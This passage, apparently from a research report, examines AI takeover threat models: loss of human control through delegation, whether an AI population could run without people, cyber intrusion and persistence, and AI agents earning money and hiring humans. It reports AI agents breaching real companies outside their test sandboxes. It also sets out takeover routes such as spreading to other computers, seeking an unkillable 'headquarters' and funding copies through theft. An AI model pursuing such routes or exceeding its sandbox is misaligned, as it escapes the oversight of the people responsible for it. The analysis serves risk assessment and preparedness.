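Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, has since worked on a way of losing control that might not be visible at all. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux describes a model he and Moon built. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track which combinations of people and AI systems can together settle a decision.

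A committee of nine that decides by majority vote shows what the model is about. Boudreaux and Moon identify three ways in which its human members could lose their influence:

- People stop taking part because software makes the decisions for them.
- AI systems become voting members. If they hold four of the nine seats, the five people can still win every vote, but only if they all agree. With five seats, the AI systems can win without any of them.
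- AI chooses which options the committee sees. If it reduces forty proposals to three, people may hold all nine votes and still choose only among outcomes the AI prefers.

Boudreaux considers the last of these the most subtle, because people would not know about the options they never saw. Each decision to delegate might be reasonable, and the result might feel like a convenience. Reversing the delegation could still be very hard. People might have lost the skills they needed, the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, and removing AI from thousands of organisations would be expensive.

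A model can show only that influence could disappear in this way. To find out whether it is disappearing, Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people overrule an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI is allowed to make. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decisions. The measurements will need careful interpretation, because if doctors overrule a diagnostic system less often each year, the system may be getting better or the doctors may have stopped checking.

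## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

Every AI system runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, using electricity from power stations that people operate. This dependence hardly matters in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, because the machines that kill everyone can also build whatever the AI needs next. Without such machines, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own power supply unless it had another way to keep the power stations running. RAND's team therefore listed the ability to keep running without people among the requirements for extinction. Forecasts of when AI might have that ability differ by decades.

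### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, answered *AGI Ruin* by pointing out that both sides can lose a conflict. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, it would probably stop running.

Without people, AI systems would first have trouble getting electricity, because power plants have many parts that break and people make and fit the replacements. The chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, so keeping a fixed number running means replacing between a seventh and a fifth of them every year. AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced chips as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, they are scattered around the world, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down. Other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

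An AI might work all of this out for itself. AI Impacts accepts that, but says the AI couldn't be confident until it had tried, and killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Robots with good hands would reduce the AI's risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still couldn't run a chip factory.

The AI could practise making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This is a good answer if the AI has to practise in secret, but a weaker one if companies ask for the practice because they want to automate their factories, since the AI could then learn most of what it needs by doing the work.

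The AI could also keep the skilled workers alive, by force or persuasion, until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that this would take the cooperation of a great many people in many countries, which is much harder to get than the help of a small, hand-picked group.

The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is that it has long-term goals, which it can't pursue if it no longer exists. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone. An AI might still be willing to die, though, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide.

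A commenter under the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter complained that the post leaves out how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so overstates difficulties that the AI could partly get around. The same post appeared on LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). One reader there argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant could have secured its independence first. Another expected the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

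All of these replies are compatible with the main point, that an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason not to kill everyone soon. They also show that this is little reassurance about the longer term, and it is no reassurance about an AI that miscalculates. One LessWrong reader imagined a system capable enough to seize data centres and communications but not to think ahead, which eventually needs maintenance and finds nobody there to do it.

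### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone to replace the vaguer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). She means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Robots would first have to repair the power stations and data centres as fast as they wore out. The AI population could grow for a while by improving its software, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. After that it would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations to run them. To keep growing for centuries, it would also have to get around shortages, cope with its own pollution and protect itself from geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects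 this to require science far beyond what people know today.

That last part makes her definition stricter than the extinction question requires. An AI population that could only keep today's kind of industry going for fifty years would not meet it, but could still keep running after killing everyone.

An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how capable it is. An AI may know exactly how to run a power station but have no robots to do the physical work that people still do there. Cotra doesn't expect this to cause a long delay, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the AI is good enough.

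### Two forecasts

Cotra wrote in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, disagreed, and the magazine Asterisk invited them to debate the question. Their estimates remained far apart in the resulting piece, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives less than a 10% chance that such a population will exist within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never will at 10 or 20%.

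Cotra's forecast covers two routes. In the first, people and AI systems build enough capable robots to run everything. In the second, a superintelligence directs laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, bypassing most of today's industry. This second route depends on new science and closely resembles the nanotechnology that this line of argument was meant to avoid. Cotra thinks the second route could plausibly come first and finds it hard to give it a very low probability.

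She gives no figure for robots alone. In the debate she calls her estimate a "10-year 50% forecast", so the probability would fall below half without the second route, but she does not say how far. She says the forecast comes from expecting companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, along with large increases in AI's general intelligence, which suggests that robots account for a good part of it. People who quote her ten years as the date for a takeover by ordinary means are therefore attributing to her a forecast she did not make.

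### Bodies or brains

Humanoid robots can already walk, dance and pick things up, but they are still not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the AI controlling them is bad, which was also the problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added an argument she attributed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that robots do not yet have the sensors to collect the data an AI would need to learn this kind of touch. She said the usual answer is that a robot can make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as driverless cars make up for poor vision with lidar and radar.

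The best evidence for Cotra's side comes from people working with remote-controlled machines and prosthetics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. In each case a human brain does skilled work with a simple hand, so a good enough AI should be able to do the same.

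This shows that poor hands can do a lot, but not that they can do everything an industry needs fast enough. Binder acknowledges that people used remote control only where nobody could be there in person, which suggests it was a poor substitute everywhere else. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

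### Robots that break

Lee's other doubt about robot bodies is harder to answer. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals when cut.

Binder's own example shows how costly breakdowns can be. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If a motor in its elbow wears out after one week, it has earned only $5,040. An AI population with no people to help it would face the same problem. Suppose that making one robot takes 30 days of robot labour, including the mining and the parts. Robots that last a week could never replace themselves, however many there were at the start. Robots that last two years could do enough work to replace themselves 24 times over, which would leave plenty of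 labour for power stations and chip factories.

Lee bases much of his caution on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company behind them is now much bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, although he can't think of any breakthrough they needed. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the company would take to reach 99.99%. A machine that meets a thousand situations a day would fail ten times a day at 99% and once every ten days at 99.99%.

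These are only two examples, and both companies had to satisfy customers, regulators and the public. An AI population on its own would not face those demands, but it would need to handle every failure itself.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

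Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, because AI chips are in short supply and automating the work would let them make more. She adds that by then AI may be much better at working things out from textbooks and a few bad first attempts. Lee agrees that building more chip factories would be very profitable, but he isn't sure companies would do it through automation. He says that most of the routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already, and that the people who remain are there to deal with what goes wrong.

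If everyone died, the AI's survival would depend heavily on how long it took to relearn the missing knowledge. If that took twenty years and the chips lasted seven, the AI would run out of chips first. Some people who take the extinction scenarios seriously reply that a small AI population could keep running for a long time on the equipment people left behind while it slowly rebuilt the rest. That reply assumes that the AI starts with robots that can repair one another and a power source that doesn't depend on the grid. The argument covers only bare survival over a very long time, and nobody has tested any part of it.

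### How quickly factories could make the robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. That growth started from a tiny base, however, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

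Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40, and current world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030, producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible.

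If output doubled every year after that, the total number built would pass 100 million in about four years from a starting rate of 5 million a year, or about five and a half years from 1.5 million. That is roughly seven to eight and a half years after the jump in demand, somewhat sooner than Lee's 10 to 20 years. These figures don't include robots helping to build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to speed up production after the first few waves.

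Annual doubling is a reasonable guess for how fast a fully automated economy would grow after a slow start. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because robots and the tools for making them are scarce today, and Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy's production to take several years.

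Lee and the more optimistic forecasters do not disagree much about manufacturing. They differ mainly about when it can begin in earnest, since all of these calculations start from a robot that can already do the work. Cotra expects that to be soon because, as she explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she thinks AI will take over AI research within a few years and the resulting systems will learn new skills, including operating robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Anyone who doubts that step, as Tadepalli does for expertise outside AI research, has good reason to prefer a date closer to Lee's.

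### The robots of 2026

Actual production of humanoid robots is growing fast but remains small. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports about 13,000 shipped in 2025, a little below Epoch AI's estimate. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 for the first half of 2026 alone, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 for the same period.

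The two reports for 2026 seem to conflict on how the robots are used. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, while Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. They may classify the same robots differently, since a robot rented out to dance is both entertainment and a commercial use. Counterpoint Research's breakdown is more useful here because it separates manufacturing, at 13%, from warehouses and logistics, at 5%. Together those come to about 4,000 robots worldwide in half a year, many of them in pilot projects.

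TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 shipments by 2030. That would be about thirty times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, but still far too few to run the world's mines, power stations and factories.

### How many people an AI population needs

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more to governments. One is based on how many people's work an AI population still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees.

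Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI systems could need before they need none. Cotra asks Lee to imagine millions of robots and only about a thousand people, who need no special training because they wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, if people were willing to put up with it. But he expects the AI to need tens of millions of people. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and if a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine.

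Binder's calculation supports Lee more than it first appears to. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, so the last few tasks would hardly slow the economy. But a twentieth of the world's present workforce is about 180 million people. An economy can therefore be 95% automated and growing explosively while its AI systems still depend completely on people. Lee thinks the market will favour this arrangement, with cheap specialised machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

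How hard a takeover would be depends partly on whether the AI needs tens of millions of human workers or a few thousand. Tens of millions of workers need farms, hospitals, schools and shops, so an AI that relied on them would have to keep whole countries functioning. Mass killing would also hurt it badly. If it depended on 20 million particular workers and a plague killed 97% of people at random, as in Clymer's story, only 600,000 of those workers would be left. A few thousand workers could live in one town, and Cotra points out that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

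The number also bears on how strongly people can bargain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an AI that does not care about people but wants resources they hold. In the model, people keep what they need only while the AI's dependence on them and the losses from a conflict together exceed the share they need. As the AI's dependence disappears, so do its gains from trading with people. The model assumes that the AI is indifferent, so the result is not evidence that AI will be. The result leads to much the same conclusion about institutions as Kulveit and colleagues reached, except that laws would protect people if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage.

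### Control before independence

An AI could rule people while still depending on them. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior British officials administered India, and they depended on the labour of its roughly 300 million people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did key physical tasks.

An AI's dependence on human workers gives them power over it only if they can coordinate a refusal to work. Many of them would have ordinary jobs at ordinary companies and might not know that their work kept a hostile system running. Even if they knew, a strike that shut down the AI's power stations would also cut off their own electricity. Self-sufficiency is therefore a reasonable test of whether AI could survive human extinction, but a poor test of whether people are safe from a takeover. In *AI 2027*, people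 have probably lost control by the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the AI can manage without them.

Robots would also make a takeover easier before they made AI independent of people. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a software update might one day put millions of robots under the control of an enemy, whether a foreign state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They worry most about robots that combine human-level AI, high mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computing, because whoever controlled them could use them for so many different tasks.

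Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, setting minimum security standards, favouring specialised machines over general ones, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. If Lee is right, specialised robots have a second advantage, because they leave some work that only people can do. Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, but they still want governments to start now, because it will probably be too late once the robots are in use. Binder is more pessimistic and expects any country that restricts the robots to lose the industry to one that does not.

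### What would settle it

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track how quickly robotic hands improve and how well general-purpose robots cope with unfamiliar situations. If the robots stopped getting better at coping with unfamiliar situations, she would move her forecast for the robot route later. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

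If specialised machines spread quickly and humanoids did not, Cotra would see automation taking over more of the industry behind AI, as she expects, but Lee would conclude that people still played an essential role that robots would not soon fill. This is why he calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine".

Shipments alone are a weak measure while most humanoids perform on stage or collect data. The average time a robot works before it needs a human to repair it would be a better measure. Trials in which skilled people remotely operate current robots in a power station or a chip factory would also be more informative. If the operators could do nearly all of the work, the robots' bodies are good enough and Cotra is right that their AI is holding them back. If they could not, better AI would not help much until the robots had better hands.

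The most useful evidence would be a map of everything that goes into producing and running AI, showing which steps people do and how many people do them. Cotra says she is craving one. Planned Obsolescence suggests expressing the result as the share of output that would disappear if the people stopped working. For farming that share is still 100%, as it was in the Middle Ages, because a tractor does nothing without a driver. Before the share for AI production clearly falls below 100%, Cotra expects a confusing period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. Researchers could start now by measuring how much of the physical work at TSMC people still do.

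## Whether cyberattacks and money could give AI lasting control

An AI that still depends on people needs somewhere to run, and in most takeover stories it starts on computers that its developer can switch off. U3 and Sable therefore spread to other computers, and Karnofsky's AI systems look for a "headquarters" that nobody can shut down. They all also need money to pay for computers, electricity and helpers.

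Stealing money and computing time doesn't require new technology, since criminals do both every week. But an AI with nowhere else to run would have to stay on the company computers it seized, unlike a gang that can leave after collecting a ransom.

### Getting in, staying in and taking charge

Breaking into a computer, keeping access to it and using it to control physical machinery are different tasks, and an attacker who is good at one may fail at the next.

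Breaking in favours the attacker, who needs only one opening. If an organisation has 200 systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of being open to attack on a given day, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

For a similar reason, defenders have the advantage when an intruder tries to stay in a system. If they have a 1% chance of noticing the intruder each day, its chance of lasting a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. If an AI placed a thousand copies of itself in different organisations, and defenders had to find each one separately, about 26 would last the year. In practice, a security company that finds one copy tells its other customers what to look for, so one discovery may expose hundreds.

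An intruder may also survive without controlling much. The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected millions of them from late 2008. Security companies and internet registries then blocked most of the addresses it took instructions from. Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, but its makers had largely lost the use of them. A copy of an AI would depend less on outside instructions, but a leading model needs several expensive chips, while a worm fits on a home computer. Most of those chips are in data centres whose owners charge by the hour and have good reason to check who is using them.

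Physical control is harder still. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. The attack showed that hackers could cut power remotely, but could not keep it off while people had manual switches and were free to use them. To govern a city, an AI would have to keep the power stations working, and it would need human engineers for that until robots could do the job.

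### A record year for software flaws

A security flaw reported in widely used software normally gets an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally had 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

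Software companies have seen the same surge. According to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026), Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and one update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11 in the equivalent update the year before.

Attackers have also used more flaws, but the increase is smaller. Vulnerability counts doubled while exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Cisco's security research unit, Talos (Hinton, 2026). Greig (2026) gives the count by Google's threat analysts, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* covers the first half of the year.

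| Who counted | Flaws published | Flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, change over a year | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | From 5,045 a month to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | About 35,000 | 495, or 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, flaws found with AI | 1,061 | 14, or 1.3% |
| Cisco Talos, Microsoft's October update | 1,415 | 1 |

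Google's count averages nearly 18 exploited flaws a month, up about two-thirds from fewer than 11 a month in 2025. VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4%, but if the total number of flaws doubles, even a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. Even so, AI has so far helped people find flaws much more than it has helped them attack.

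The figures are limited as evidence about takeover because they cover only detected attacks by criminals and spies. An AI that entered computers quietly and damaged nothing would hardly show up in them.

### Slow repairs and fast attacks

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in important software. By mid-2026 it had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVE entries, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*. By 9 November, the number of entries had risen to 442. That month, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

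Some of those findings may prove harmless, but someone has to check them. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, participants described growing workloads at every stage, from checking reports to installing fixes. Many widely used programs have only a few maintainers, often volunteers, who cannot work faster just because more reports arrive.

Attackers have become quicker to exploit flaws. The average time they took fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, a senior adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that companies have already announced than to look for unknown ones. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in one company's remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were using it within a week after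 the flaw was published.

The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly the victim installs repairs. A company that takes 30 days to install one used to be exposed for about 27 of them and is now exposed for 29. A company that takes two days used to finish a day before the average attack and now finishes a day after it. Faster attacks therefore hurt careful organisations most, including those that run power grids and data centres, unless those organisations can also speed up their repairs.

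### When AI agents entered real companies

People are still behind most of these attacks. But in 2026, AI systems also broke into real companies that nobody had told them to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Carrier Management reports that the breach took the agents hours and would probably have taken a person weeks. The agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant to keep them inside an isolated test environment.

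Google had a similar accident. In May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI security. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes two human mistakes. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real internet domain, and some test environments accidentally had internet access. Gemini got in through weak or publicly exposed passwords. Google said the model stopped when it worked out that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that the incident was not a case of misalignment. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own model that summer (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

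These accidents are good evidence that current AI can break into some real organisations without a person guiding it, and that developers sometimes fail to isolate the systems they test. They are weak evidence about whether AI could keep its access, because Gemini was not trying to and left when it recognised its mistake. The companies that ran the tests also had records of what their models had done. The victim of an AI running on unknown computers would have no such records and might not know that an AI was responsible.

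### Robot Insurgency

RAND built an exercise around that uncertainty. Smith and colleagues ran "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 players, who played senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

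The exercise begins after a huge cyberattack has hit cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that no person controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their goals are unknown.

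The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted the United States to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could not easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong first guess could ruin the right response later.

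The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They were much less sure how to shut down dangerous machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could switch them off selectively, or how to work quickly enough with the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might disable a software switch.

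In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, because the country might need those machines to recover. The players concluded that the United States had neither the necessary plans nor the means to carry them out.

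This is useful evidence about preparation. If experienced officials spend a two-hour meeting asking for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, the government should probably have one before a crisis. The conflict over China would also arise in any real attack with the same uncertainty.

But the exercise cannot show that such an attack is likely or even possible. RAND wrote the spread of the agents into the scenario, so the players never tested whether AI could break in so widely or keep control of factories. RAND also wrote the second half in advance, so no decision in the first half could have stopped the AI. Four short runs, with small changes between them, are too few to show what governments would usually do. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better tools or ready-made plans for the players. Comparing those runs with the first four would show whether these tools or plans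 improve the players' decisions, but not whether the decisions would work.

### Recovering afterwards

The RAND players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care because they expected the AI to have damaged the existing ones beyond easy repair. The shipping company Maersk faced a smaller version of this problem in June 2017, when a destructive program called NotPetya wiped computers throughout the company. The only surviving copy of the records that controlled access to its network was at an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the local server offline before the attack. Staff started from that copy and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while handling much of the cargo by hand.

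Maersk's experience suggests that large organisations can recover from very severe attacks if they have a clean copy of what they lost and people who can work without computers. But Maersk was lucky to have the copy, and the program that attacked it did not react to the repairs. An AI that was still running might interfere with repairs, so people would need equipment and backups that they were sure it had never touched. Nobody has yet had to recover from an AI that spread on purpose, and ordinary cyberattacks provide only partial evidence of how such a recovery would go.

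Recovery would be easier if it started early, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Officials might hesitate with good reason, because turning off networks would itself do great harm. The players in the RAND exercise asked for estimates of that harm but had none.

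### Agents that earn their own money

Money matters so much in the scenarios because an AI that pays for computing time looks like any other customer, while one that steals it has to hide from the computers' owner.

AI agents already handle money for people. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting customers connect an agent to their accounts to trade and make payments for them, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). The customer still owns the account. Projects such as Conway and Moltbook have given agents more independence, and agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Some researchers fear that such AI systems may soon spread through the internet like an invasive species.

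There is little public evidence about how well such agents do. A payment shows that an agent can receive money, but not that it covers all its costs or could operate without the people who set it up. In spring 2025 Anthropic let an older Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Later versions did better, though people still did the physical work and Anthropic supplied the premises.

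An AI agent can fund more copies of itself only if it earns more than it costs to run. If each copy costs $2 an hour and earns $3, two copies can pay for a third. But companies sell similar AI to everyone, and a business using it could offer the same work for little more than $2 an hour without having to hide. Competition would tend to remove the rogue agent's profit, unless the agent was much better than anything on sale or made money illegally.

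Crime can bring in far larger sums. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That would buy 50,000 advanced AI chips at roughly $30,000 each, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity. This is a lot of computing power, though the largest AI data centres have several times as many chips. But the money would be hard to spend. Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record, so investigators could follow the stolen funds from account to account, and exchanges froze some of them. A seller of 50,000 chips would also want to know who was buying. North Korea's hackers have a state to protect them, which an AI might not.

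An AI could therefore probably pay to run a few copies of itself well before it could finance a rival to the leading AI companies. A few copies might be enough for it to survive, but an AI that wanted power over governments would need either much more computing power or people willing to act for it.

### Whether attack is outrunning defence

In 2026 AI found software flaws faster than people could repair them, which favours attackers for now. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, because the amount of old code is finite. That is plausible for any one program, but companies are also using AI to write new code, which will have its own flaws. The total number of flaws may not fall unless companies check the new code more carefully than they checked the old.

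Mathematical proofs could change this for defenders, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, while a repair removes only one. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. But a proof covers only the property it states, and some of Claude's proofs show only that particular test programs cannot crash in a certain way on inputs up to a set size. A proof about code also could not have kept Gemini out of companies whose passwords were easy to guess or find.

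AI may also weaken protections that defenders had assumed were secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

Over several years, defenders could well gain an advantage over attackers, because they own the software, can search it for flaws before releasing it, and can use the best AI models openly. The advantage would be greatest where organisations install security updates quickly. Hospitals, small companies and old industrial equipment would remain easier targets, and these might be enough for an AI that only needed somewhere to run, if they had suitable chips. To control an army or a power grid, an AI would have to get past stronger defences and then stop people from retaking control.

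This assumes the defenders' AI is on their side. In Clymer's story and in *AI 2027*, the dangerous system belongs to the developer and already does much of the developer's work. An AI that finds a company's flaws, writes its repairs and watches its network doesn't need to break in, and better defensive tools would give it more control if people relied on it to run them. The defences that would still work are those it cannot operate, such as the manual switches in Ukraine's substations.

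## Whether AI could get enough people to help

A manual switch protects a power grid only if the people who can use it are willing to. An AI that wants to rule needs most people not to stop it, and until robots can replace human workers, it also needs some people to work for it. How hard that help would be to get depends on what the AI wanted from them.

### Workers, allies and bystanders

Takeover scenarios rely on three groups of people. Unwitting workers do a job for pay without knowing that an AI is behind it. Knowing allies serve the AI deliberately, perhaps for money or out of fear. Bystanders don't help the AI, but they don't vote, strike or fight against it either.

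In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines humans helping to manufacture robots, some unwittingly and some as allies. In the race ending of AI 2027, bystanders matter most. The AI uses its persuasive skill to smooth its rollout, and the people who still oppose it lose credibility. But people already wanted the rollout, so the AI has less persuading to do.

An AI may be able to recruit workers with wages alone. Allies have to accept a serious risk, though a scenario may need only a few of them. If the public is hostile, an AI that needs bystanders not to interfere has to change the opinions of millions of people and keep them changed until it is too late to resist.

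### Help for wages

AI agents can already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened for that purpose in February 2026, now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer after noticing that it was running low.

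Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job posts that were public on 20 February. The posts offered 12,049 places and attracted 50,953 applications, about four for each place. Median pay was $25 per worker. A third of the posts came through channels built for software, though people could use them too. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who used the software channels, so applicants had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them.

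There is much less evidence that the work got done. Posters had marked only 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those listed no hired worker. Far more people were willing to work than there were real jobs.

The law also hasn't settled who employs a person hired by an AI agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity, so somebody else must be the party to its contract with a worker. That might be the agent's developer, the account owner or the website, and until the law settles which, nobody has a clear duty to know what the work is for.

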